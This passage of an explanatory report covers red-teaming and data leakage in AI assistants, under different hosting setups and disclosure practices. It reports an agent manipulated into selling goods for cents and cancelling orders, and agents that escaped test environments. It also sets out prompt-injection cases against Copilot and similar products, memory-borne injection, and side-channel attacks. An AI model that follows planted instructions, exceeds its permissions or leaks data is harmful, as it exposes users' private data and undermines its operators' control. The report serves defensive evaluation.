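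Besides these four cases, Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports Reprompt, an earlier one-click flaw in the consumer assistant that exposed the user's name, location and details from past chats. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes further flaws in both the business and consumer versions, which Microsoft has also repaired. Other companies have had the same problem. By June 2025 Willison had listed 17 affected products and features, including ones from Google, Amazon, Slack and Anthropic, and Varonis has since found a one-click flaw in the AI assistant of the software company Atlassian.

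A list of successful attacks is good evidence that the weakness is widespread but poor evidence about whether models are improving, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. Ravia and Varonis show that their attacks worked but give no success rates. The number of published flaws can also rise because more researchers are looking or assistants have more features to attack.

Some of the recurrence has nothing to do with the model. SearchLeak combined one prompt injection with two long-known kinds of web flaw, and Varonis says the attack needed all three. In ReLeak, the same basic weakness led to three published attacks because data could leave by three routes. If Microsoft had closed those routes earlier, these attacks would have stolen nothing, even if the model had remained just as easy to trick.

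The more hopeful view is based on measured attack success rates. On Gray Swan's newer benchmark, for example, the rate fell by more than half between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Anthropic also relies increasingly on its safeguards. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison notes that the company has made auto mode the default on several plans for its coding tool Claude Code, and he takes this as a sign of real confidence.

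Unlike a list of flaws, these tests count failed attacks as well as successful ones, so they can show improvement. But they cover Anthropic's models in scenarios that testers chose, and they don't show how Copilot would have performed. They also miss new attack techniques and new routes for getting data out, which the published Copilot attacks depended on.

A model can follow hostile instructions far less often than its predecessor and still follow some of them. An attacker who can practise on their own copy of a product needs to find only one email that works, and can then send it to thousands of people. Lower success rates make that email harder to find, which helps a lot against ordinary criminals but less against a patient specialist.

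The falling rates are a reasonable argument for letting a company's assistant handle routine mail, but they don't yet justify giving the same assistant strangers' emails, the salary list and an unrestricted way to send data outside the company. Microsoft's red team similarly assumes that untrusted input can make a model produce any output.

Better evidence would come from sending the same hostile emails to successive versions of one assistant, using invented data, and recording separately whether the model followed the instructions and whether any data got out. If the model followed them less often each time, that would support the hopeful reading. If it followed them as often as before and only the ways data could get out had changed, the vendor would have fixed those routes but not the model's tendency to obey hostile instructions. The company can run this test on its own email assistant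 after every update, adding new attacks each time in case the model has only learned to resist the old ones.

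## Where the model runs and who keeps the data

Microsoft repaired the Copilot flaws on its own servers, which customers couldn't search for signs of theft. A company that ran the model itself could search its own records, but it would have to find and fix such flaws without Microsoft's help. Who runs the model also affects who stores the conversations. Several documented exposures of chatbot data came from that storage, without any attack on a model.

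### Four ways to run the email assistant

Employees could paste their emails into a consumer app such as ChatGPT or claude.ai. The company's engineers could build the assistant on an API, an interface through which their software sends prompts to a model on the model developer's servers. They could use a private cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, where a cloud company runs the model and the customer reaches it through its own cloud account. Or they could download an open-weight model and run it on the company's machines. The table shows who usually controls what, though contracts can change some of it.

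| | Consumer app | API | Private cloud service | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Developer | Developer and cloud company | The company has its own copy |
| Instructions | Developer's system prompt, plus the user's settings | The company | The company | The company |
| Safeguards | Developer | Developer, plus any the company adds | Developer and cloud company, plus any the company adds | Only those the company adds |
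| Updates | Developer | Developer, though the company can often choose a version | Developer and cloud company | The company |
| Logs | Developer | Developer, and the company for its own software | Cloud company, the customer and sometimes the developer | The company |
| Network | Public internet | Usually the public internet | Often a private connection | The company's own |
| What a red team can test | The finished product, as a user | The model's replies and the company's software | The same, plus the cloud account's permissions and network settings | Everything, including weights, servers and logs |

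Testers of a consumer app can't remove the system prompt or the filters, so they often can't tell whether the prompt, a filter or the model itself stopped an attack. With an API, they can change the instructions and repeat the test, but they can't access the developer's servers and logs, so their company relies on contracts and audits for those. If the company runs the model on its own machines, testers can also repeat a test months later against exactly the same model.

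### Claude Opus 5 with and without a system prompt

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 both through the API without a system prompt and on claude.ai with a nearly final version of the app's system prompt, according to the model's system card. The tests that used single requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages.

| | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmless response | 96.34% | 98.54% |
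| Harmless requests that the model refused | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Child-safety conversations handled appropriately throughout | 86% | 99% |

On claude.ai, the rate of harmful responses fell from 3.66% to 1.46%. Refusals of harmless requests rose about fivefold but stayed below 0.5%. The three other models that Anthropic tested in both settings also gave fewer harmful responses on claude.ai.

Anthropic attributes the difference to the system prompt. Production safeguards, such as real-time probes, were left out of both the claude.ai and API tests, so they can't explain it. The thinking setting might explain part of it, because Opus 5 always thinks before answering on claude.ai, while the API figures combine results with and without thinking. Rerunning the API test with the app's system prompt and thinking turned on would settle the question.

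These tests concern misuse, in which a user asks for something harmful. The model had no access to a mailbox, so the tests don't measure how often it would reveal a salary. But they show that the same weights can behave differently in two products, which is a good reason not to rely on a claude.ai result when judging an assistant built on the API. A prompt that reduces misuse also won't necessarily reduce leaks to the same degree. In the healthcare test described earlier, two small models often disclosed restricted fields despite written rules.

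### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic sells its most capable model under two names. Its June 2026 launch announcement describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model. Fable has classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a competing model on its answers). The older Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead, and the user gets a notice. Mythos has some of these safeguards lifted and is open only to approved organisations. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released in November.

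Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so the large difference between the products comes from the safeguards around the model. In Anthropic's cyber evaluations, classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks, although nobody in those tests tried to evade the classifiers. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world. In the harmful-request test, which left out production safeguards, the two models gave harmless responses at nearly the same rate, 96.94% for Fable and 97.09% for Mythos.

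This comparison also concerns misuse. The classifiers look for dangerous subjects, which don't include a colleague's salary. The fallback could still affect a leak test. If an employee asks for a summary of emails about a security breach, the classifiers may send the request to a model that is more or less resistant to planted instructions, so testers need to record both the model they requested and the model that answered.

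### Scale AI's test of open and closed models

In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) report a larger difference between models. Their employer, Scale AI, sent six models 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another model judged the replies, counting a reply as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best were under 1%.

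The test doesn't isolate the effect of hosting, so it can't show that self-hosting is riskier. The open and closed models were trained differently, and closed services may add their own filters. The closed models also differed a great deal from one another, even though their developers controlled the weights of all of them. A test of hosting would send the same prompts to the same open-weight model on its maker's service and on the company's server.

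The prompts also asked for help with attacks, so a model could fail every one of them without disclosing anyone's data. For the email assistant, whether a model will explain an attack matters much less than whether it follows instructions in a stranger's email. Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, companies and governments, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Scale itself recommends testing models as coding agents that write and run code, which single prompts don't test.

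### What providers keep, and for how long

An employee's conversation can end up in the chat history, the assistant's memory, the provider's records and the logs of the company's own software. Deleting it from the history may leave the other copies in place. To check for this, testers can mention an invented salary in one chat, delete the chat, ask about the salary in a new one and then search every log they can reach, though they can't search the provider's records.

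Retention limits how much a thief can find. If employees send r prompts a day and the provider deletes each prompt after T days, the number in storage is about

r × T

If 1,000 employees each send 20 prompts a day, the stored records contain 600,000 prompts with 30-day retention and 20,000 with one-day retention. A thief who copies the records once gets all of them. One who keeps access for d more days gets r × (T + d) prompts, where r is the number sent per day and T is the retention period in days. After ten more days, that is 800,000 prompts with 30-day retention and 220,000 with one-day retention. Short retention therefore reduces the loss by a larger proportion in a quick theft than when an intruder stays.

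Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts and replies. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* sets a 30-day retention period on every platform that offers the models, including other companies' clouds. So a customer could use a private cloud service and still have its prompts retained under the developer's rules. Consumer plans didn't change, because Anthropic already kept those conversations for safety purposes.

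Anthropic wanted the records so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests and reduce false alarms. It promised to log all human access to them, to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train new models on them.

Three months later, Anthropic announced an alternative in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Eligible customers were to have zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system was ready. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by 23 November, enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

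The new system moves the records off Anthropic's servers but doesn't necessarily reduce them. The company's red team can now test who can open them, but the company also has to protect them. Keeping no records has a drawback too. Anthropic says that some misuse involves stolen enterprise credentials and is hard to detect without monitoring. If a thief used a payroll clerk's account to ask for salaries, a company without logs might never find out which ones the assistant revealed.

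### An open database and shared conversations

In January 2025 the cloud security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats in plain text. DeepSeek secured it promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz limited itself to listing the database's contents, and its account doesn't establish whether anyone else had accessed it first.

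A password on DeepSeek's database would have prevented the exposure, but a 30-day deletion rule wouldn't have helped, because the entries went back only to 6 January and Wiz published its findings the same month. The exposure also had nothing to do with the model's behaviour, so even a perfect score on a prompt-injection test would not have protected people who used DeepSeek's app. A company running DeepSeek's open weights on its own servers would have had none of its conversations in the database.

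Other conversations became public through a feature that worked as designed. ChatGPT let users share a chat by link and choose to make it discoverable by search engines, with a notice that it could then appear in search results. Google indexed more than 4,500 of these conversations, some of them highly personal, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI removed the option in August 2025. In *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences*, Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, who said the feature gave people too many chances to share things by accident.

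The problem continued elsewhere after the removal. Nolan (2026) reports in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* that shared Claude conversations appeared in Google results in July 2026, some reportedly with names, addresses and keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Nolan adds that the same thing had happened before with both Claude and xAI's Grok, and puts the number of exposed ChatGPT conversations at almost 100,000, far above the earlier figure. Anthropic replied that it doesn't give search engines lists of shared chats and that a person who shares a chat makes it public. The search that exposed the chats soon stopped working, but many links still opened for anyone who had them.

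Anthropic's reply is accurate about how the links work, but many people evidently expect a link to reach only the person they send it to. An employee who shares a chat about salaries with one colleague may be letting anyone on the internet read it. The link changes who receives the output, which is the fourth factor in the formula for a leak, and safer answers from the model wouldn't change that. Testers can share a chat containing invented data, open the link without logging in, then withdraw the link and try it again. If outsiders can open the shared chat, the company should turn off public sharing where the product allows it.

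### What encrypted packets reveal

Someone watching a network can learn about a conversation without opening any log. Chatbots usually stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. The encryption that protects web traffic hides the text but not its length:

size of encrypted data = size of text + C

where C is a small constant. An internet provider or the operator of a café's wifi can therefore see how long each piece of the reply is. In 2024 Weiss and colleagues used those lengths to reconstruct plausible sentences from the replies.

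In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to identify a conversation's topic from the sizes and timing of its encrypted packets. They asked 28 models whether money laundering is legal, in 100 different wordings, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to recognise the topic. For 17 of the models, they projected that an observer could identify a fifth of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about that subject.

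The leak is real, but the projected precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is fragile. The published percentages are consistent with a test of about 2,340 unrelated questions per trial. In a test of that size, a single false alarm would cut precision from 100% to 10.5% for an observer who catches half the targets. By the rule of three, finding no false alarms among 2,340 questions is compatible with a rate as high as 0.13%, or 13 per 10,000 conversations. At that rate, an observer who caught a fifth of the targets would have a precision of about 1.5%. McDonald and Bar Or also advise a conservative reading.

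Their results measure a leak. They come closer than the misuse tests to isolating the effect of the host, because three OpenAI models ran on both OpenAI's service and Microsoft's. The table shows the best classifier's score, which combines precision with the share of target conversations found and has a maximum of 100%.

| Model | Hosted by OpenAI | Hosted by Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 98.6% | 93.4% |
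| GPT-4.1 mini | 98.0% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 97.1% | 91.0% |

All three leaked less on Microsoft's service. But GPT-4o mini's score there rose from 91.3% to 97.5% between two rounds of data collection with the same type of classifier, before any fix. Conditions other than the host can evidently change the score by as much as the differences in the table. DeepSeek R1 scored above 99% on both DeepSeek's service and Microsoft's.

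All of these results predate the fixes. OpenAI and xAI dealt with the problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or didn't respond. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece of a reply. On Microsoft's GPT-4o mini this lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think this probably removes the practical risk from current attacks, though the timing of the packets still leaks some information.

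Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, were 97.7% accurate at identifying which of ten models had replied and 76.7% accurate at identifying which of six kinds of prompt the user had sent, compared with 10% and about 17% for guessing. The study is about cloud services, but the researchers ran open-weight models on their own server, so the results don't show whether the commercial fixes work. They do suggest that self-hosting leaves this channel open to anyone who can watch the company's network. The email assistant could send each reply in one piece, which would hide the individual lengths but still reveal the total, and employees would have to wait for the whole reply before they could start reading.

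### Taking the model in-house

With a self-hosted model, the company can keep its emails from reaching a model provider, and it decides when to update. Nobody can withdraw a model that a company has already downloaded, whereas Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time after their launch.

A company that hosts its own model has to patch the server software, filter inputs and outputs, control who can send prompts, and protect the logs, all of which a provider would otherwise do. An open-weight model comes without the probes and classifiers that providers add to hosted ones, so red-teaming results for a hosted product don't apply to a self-hosted model.

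Many operators neglect even access control. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) examined model servers on the public internet, including ones running Ollama, a popular program for hosting open-weight models. In its sample of 384 requests to Ollama services, 75% of attempts to list the installed models and 57% of attempts to generate text succeeded. An open server doesn't necessarily expose past conversations, but if the company had fine-tuned the model on its emails, a stranger could try to extract salaries from the weights.

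A local server doesn't guarantee that prompts stay local. *OllamaDrama* (2026), which describes a decoy server for measuring attacks on such servers, notes that Ollama can pass requests to models in the cloud. An employee who selects a cloud model could send confidential emails to an outside provider through a program the company regards as self-hosted. Testers can check for this by blocking the server's outgoing connections and seeing which models still answer.

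Self-hosting may well be better for a company with a capable security team and very sensitive mail. A small firm that would leave the server unpatched is probably safer with a provider whose contract strictly limits data retention.

### Separating customers and departments

Providers serve many customers from the same machines, and companies often share machines among their departments. To save time, servers keep the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way, so the second reply begins sooner. McDonald and Bar Or cite work by Zheng and colleagues in which an attacker sharing a server used these timing differences to infer what other people had typed.

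Giving each customer a separate cache stops customers from timing each other's caches, but the server then repeats work it could have shared. *Isonomy* (2026) proposes a way to protect every request from such timing leaks while keeping nearly the throughput of full sharing. A company can ask its provider whether customers share a cache, and on its own servers it can test for sharing with two accounts and invented prompts.

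Within a company, sales staff shouldn't see payroll's conversations with a model. In *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose giving each department its own model instance, document store and memory on a self-hosted system, and destroying each conversation after use. They rate the leak risk of this design as "minimal, nearly none", compared with moderate for an API and high for a consumer app. These ratings are judgements, and their own test results were less reassuring.

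The separation withstood 92% of 55 attacks. The remaining risk came from misconfigured credentials and from logging systems shared by departments. Deletion had an average success rate of 76.75% over 72 tests, including searches for traces on users' devices and on servers. Since the researchers tested their own design, an independent red team might find more weaknesses.

Shared logs can undo the separation between departments' data. If payroll and sales have separate document stores but their conversations go to the same log, anyone who can search that log can read both departments' conversations. To check for this, testers can put a different invented name into each department's chats, then search for each name from the other department's accounts and from those of the engineers who maintain the logs.

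Zhang, Wang and colleagues estimate that the hardware for each separate copy of a large model costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Because ordinary use doesn't change the model's weights, departments can usually share one copy of them as long as their documents, memories, caches and logs are kept separate. But if the company fine-tunes the model on payroll's records, sales needs a different copy.

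## How companies use and disclose findings, and what exercises miss

If testers discover that sales staff can search payroll's conversations, the finding does the company little good until someone separates the logs. The repair costs money and may delay a launch, and the managers who have to approve it are often the ones who want to launch. Two interview studies show how such pressures, along with testers' own habits, affect what red teams find and what companies do with the findings.

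### Testing at the last moment

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red team generative AI or work closely with those who do. The interviewees included company employees, contractors, university researchers and an outside expert on a government project. More than half had less than a year of experience.

Eleven people described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four said it took place just before release, when a serious finding is most expensive to address. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the defenders should be allowed to win. Another had broken into a weather-forecasting product and could pause the sensors linked to its AI. The flaw was in the system's architecture, the defenders could not fix it, and managers ordered the attacks to stop.

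The email assistant could easily run into the same problem. If testers find one overshared folder a week before launch, its owner can restrict access to it that afternoon, but if they find 3,000, the company should postpone the launch or keep the assistant out of shared folders. Somebody will be tempted to call the finding a known limitation and launch anyway.

Some employers had reduced the work to a checklist. The expert on the government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would produce them. Such a list cannot include information that only one company considers secret, such as a salary. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst.

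Staff can also know a product too well. One researcher told Ren and colleagues that red teamers who know how developers trained a model become predictable, because they tend to look for the flaws they expect from that training. The teams were often junior, and on one project six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers. Most employers offered no formal psychological support to people who spent their days reading or viewing harmful material.

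Ren and colleagues recruited partly through referrals and chose people who worked on harm to users, mostly from text or images a model generates. The interviews therefore show that these pressures exist, but not how common they are, and they provide little evidence about teams that look for data leaks. But I expect pressure to let the defenders win wherever one manager is responsible for both the test and the launch date.

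### What red-team datasets leave out

The prompts that testers reuse also have gaps. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse datasets of attack prompts. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry. The study excluded datasets about security exploits, so it is only indirect evidence about leak testing, but the habits it describes would cause problems in leak testing too.

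Twenty of the 22 people treated red teaming as finding as many prompts as possible that make a model fail. None had worked with anyone outside computer science on red teaming. Ten reused existing datasets, and so adopted other people's definitions of harm. One found that most entries in a dataset of more than 100 harmful actions were rewordings of other entries. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from a benchmark because he disagreed with the labels.

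Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that this way of working overlooks context, the type of interaction and the particular users affected. For example, a request for the salary list is proper from a payroll clerk but a possible leak from anyone else, so a dataset that stores only the prompt and a label can't classify it. Each entry would also need the account, its permissions and the accessible files.

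Nineteen interviewees studied single prompts and replies. Such tests would miss an attack like CoSnitch, which can use the assistant's memory to carry instructions into later conversations.

Interviewees also rarely asked whom a failure would hurt. In a privacy test, the person whose data is revealed is usually not the person asking, and may not use the product. If a team recruits only keen users of the email assistant, it will hear a lot about bad summaries but nothing from the colleague whose medical letter is in the shared folder.

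### Reassurance or evidence

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Michael Feffer and four colleagues, says companies and policymakers engage in "security theater" when they present red teaming as an answer to every risk. The term refers to measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. The researchers examined public accounts of six exercises, on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and early versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it, which attacker to assume or what to report.

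All six exercises found problems, and none led the developer to withhold the model. Only half produced public examples of the harmful behaviour. Crowdsourced testers had 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to return to whatever was easiest to break. Feffer and colleagues still see some value in the exercises because each one exposed failures that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

The six releases are weaker evidence than they seem, because a developer can reasonably fix a problem and then release the model. The stronger complaint is that developers gave few details, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether the fixes had worked.

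The survey also shows that little of the research concerned privacy. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech. Another 19 dealt only with risks that people agree are dangerous, a category in which Feffer and colleagues include leaks of private information, and 14 dealt with both kinds. So at most a third of the papers could have covered leaks. This classification of leaks is doubtful, because it assumes that a tester can recognise one without context.

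Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming focuses too narrowly on models. They want red teams to examine a system at seven stages, from the first proposal to retirement, and to include managers, lawyers and other non-technical staff. The team would start by asking whether the task needs AI and finish by checking whether old backups still contain personal data. They also want more attention to insiders.

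They offer no comparison showing that broader exercises find more, but the incidents in earlier sections support their argument. DeepSeek's open database, Copilot's labelling error and the searchable chats all had causes outside the model. A team with such a broad brief may not test anything thoroughly, so each stage still needs a specific harm to test for.

### How far practice has answered the critics

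Microsoft already tests whole systems and has found an outdated video component that a model-only test would miss. This answers the objection from Majumdar and colleagues for only one company, which has unusual resources. Even there, the central team attacks only a small part of what the company releases.

Sinha and colleagues propose treating AI red teaming as a branch of security red teaming. Three of them, including Feffer, also wrote the "security theater" paper, so the proposal is meant more to address that paper's criticisms than to dispute them. It draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. None of the AI papers reported a stage for agreeing on terms before the test, and none of the conventional papers described an attack on an AI component.

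Some researchers reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own disclosure centres and bounty programmes, and that applying security's rules could give a young field the wrong structure. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers ignore the distinction, which is surely true of data theft. But security testing starts from an adversary, and an employee who asks an innocent question and receives a colleague's medical letter isn't one. A team that adopts security methods therefore has to add ordinary users to its list of actors, as Microsoft does.

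Other criticisms have weakened since 2024. The OWASP manual gives testers a common set of phases, and the leading laboratories publish far more about their attacks. Test results can now also limit who may use a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block a model even from internal use, and Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved organisations. However, these restrictions concern dangerous abilities and misbehaviour by the model, not leaks of customers' data.

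There is still no common reporting standard. There is also little public evidence about ordinary companies that build assistants on other firms' models. Late testing and pressure from managers may be as common as ever at these companies.

### What four laboratories publish about prompt injection

In spring 2026 VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta disclosed about prompt injection and found no two disclosures alike. Anthropic's entry, which lists separate results for coding, computer use and browsing, as well as external red teaming and a live bug bounty, matches the company's own documents. OpenAI's entry, a single score on known attacks, was accurate for GPT-5.5 but is now out of date.

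| Laboratory | What it has published | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 5, July 2026: results by interface, with repeated attempts, with and without safeguards | The results with safeguards apply only to products that use them |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: its own automated attacks, and Gray Swan's benchmark with up to 15 attempts | The Gray Swan result averages coding, tool use and computer use |
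| Google | Gemini 3, according to VentureBeat: a claim of greater resistance, without a figure | Gives buyers nothing to compare; the review predates Gemini 4 |
| Meta | Llama, according to VentureBeat: safeguards cut successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public benchmark of 97 tasks | Tests the safeguards, not the model in a product |

VentureBeat advises buyers to treat an interface without a published rate as untested. That rule is sensible for purchasing, but Google may well have run tests it didn't publish.

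OpenAI began to publish more in August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time and indirect attacks 3.77%. In September OpenAI dropped the old connectors test because recent models had nearly reached the maximum score. Its figures for Astra imply that the success rate of indirect attacks fell to 0.21%, one-eighteenth of Sol's rate.

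On Gray Swan's benchmark, the improvement was only about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5% within 15 attempts. OpenAI's internal test counts single attempts instead, but OpenAI had also trained Astra against GPT-Red, the automated attacker used in that test. Gray Swan's benchmark is therefore probably the better guide to how Astra handles attacks from outside OpenAI.

Even results from Gray Swan's benchmark aren't always comparable. Anthropic's July card gives a rate of 20.0% for the most capable version of GPT-5.6, while OpenAI's September card gives 27.0% for Sol. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks and Anthropic 1,130, so the set of attacks may explain the difference. For the same reason, Astra's 8.5% doesn't show how it compares with Opus 5, which scored 2.0% on the smaller set.

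Published figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released a system card for GPT-6.2 on 17 November, less than three months after Astra's. Headlines tend to omit the conditions of a test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* is based on the model's clean result in the browser test, which applies only to Anthropic's own software with safeguards turned on.

### Why a published rate is not a customer's risk

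TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product. A customer has to supply the missing quantities:

expected leaks = hostile emails × success rate × share with data in reach × share with a way out

Suppose two hypothetical companies use the same model, each receives 1,000 hostile emails a month, and 0.2% of those emails take control of the assistant. Each company then has two successful attacks a month. At the first company, the assistant can reach sensitive data in 80% of successful attacks and can send it outside the company in half of those, so the company should expect 0.8 leaks a month. At the second, the shares are 5% and 10%, so it should expect 0.01 leaks a month. The first company's risk is 80 times the second's. Halving the attacks' success rate against the model would halve both companies'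 expected leaks and leave that ratio unchanged.

The success rate may also change with the customer's instructions, tools and safeguards. A company that builds on the API doesn't automatically get the safeguards in Anthropic's own applications, so VentureBeat advises buyers to get written confirmation of which rate applies to their product.

The consequences of an attack also depend on the agent's permissions. OpenAI's automated attacker got an agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office to sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. An agent that could only recommend prices would have done much less damage. TechRepublic recommends that application code check each tool call against the user's authorisation, which works even when the model has been manipulated.

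Finally, a prompt-injection rate leaves out leaks that happen without a planted instruction. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Astra sent data where it shouldn't in 4.3% of cases, compared with 14.1% for Sol. Adding a policy on when to ask the user for approval lowered Sol's rate to 8.8% but left Astra's essentially unchanged at 4.5%. OpenAI made these tasks deliberately difficult, so rates in ordinary use should be lower. The results are still at least as relevant as the prompt-injection results to a company worried about its salary list.

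### Reporting flaws from outside

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, the company repairs it, and the researcher publishes after an agreed period. The delay keeps the method from criminals, but it also leaves customers unaware of the flaw, for about eight months in the case of CoSnitch.

This arrangement works less well for models than for ordinary software, because a weakness may have no complete fix and may affect several companies' models. Sinha and colleagues cite the method that Nasr and colleagues used to extract training data from ChatGPT. OpenAI fixed the flaw after Nasr's team reported it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Majumdar and colleagues propose a coordination centre that would forward each report to everyone registered for the affected model. They also propose legal protection for researchers who act in good faith.

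Sinha and colleagues also suggest longer deadlines for weaknesses that nobody can fully repair. The extra time is reasonable only if vendors use it to limit the damage, for instance by closing the routes through which data can leave. Otherwise, customers keep trusting a product that its maker knows is unsafe.

Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but only within published limits on which systems they may attack and how. Researchers who go outside those limits may receive no payment and have no legal protection. Terms of use can also restrict testing. One researcher told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that OpenAI had banned their laboratory from its API because the red-team prompts broke its rules.

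In October 2026, Anthropic and the security startup Cathedral disagreed about the limits of security research. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its bug bounty rules. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

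The two sides agree on more than it might seem, including that the agents got in. Cathedral may have found a serious weakness and also gone beyond what the bounty allowed. Anthropic's models may be as resistant to prompt injection as its figures indicate, since the agents came in through other software. It is also unclear whose permission the testers needed for that route, because a bounty can't authorise an attack on a supplier's systems.

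Researchers can make such disputes less likely by stopping once they have proved that access is possible, roughly as Wiz did with DeepSeek's database. Companies can help by stating whether outside suppliers are in scope and what researchers should do if they reach personal data.

### What EU law requires

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must carry out and document adversarial testing. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

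The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web, it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had got out of test environments. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

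Article 55 gives the email assistant's owner little assurance. It concerns large-scale harm, so a developer could comply without testing whether one customer's assistant reveals salaries. It also doesn't require the developer to publish the results.

Separate duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applications. An email assistant usually isn't high-risk, but it could become so if managers used it to rank applicants. Article 10 requires data governance for training, validation and test data, including records of the data's origin and checks for gaps and bias. It doesn't cover employees' access to a document search. Article 15 requires protection against manipulated training data, hostile inputs and attacks on confidentiality.

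Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, Articles 10 and 15 do not yet apply in December 2026.

Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation already requires organisations that handle personal data to secure it in proportion to the risk and, where appropriate, to test their protections regularly. A company whose email assistant can open medical letters therefore can't wait until 2027 to check who else can read them.
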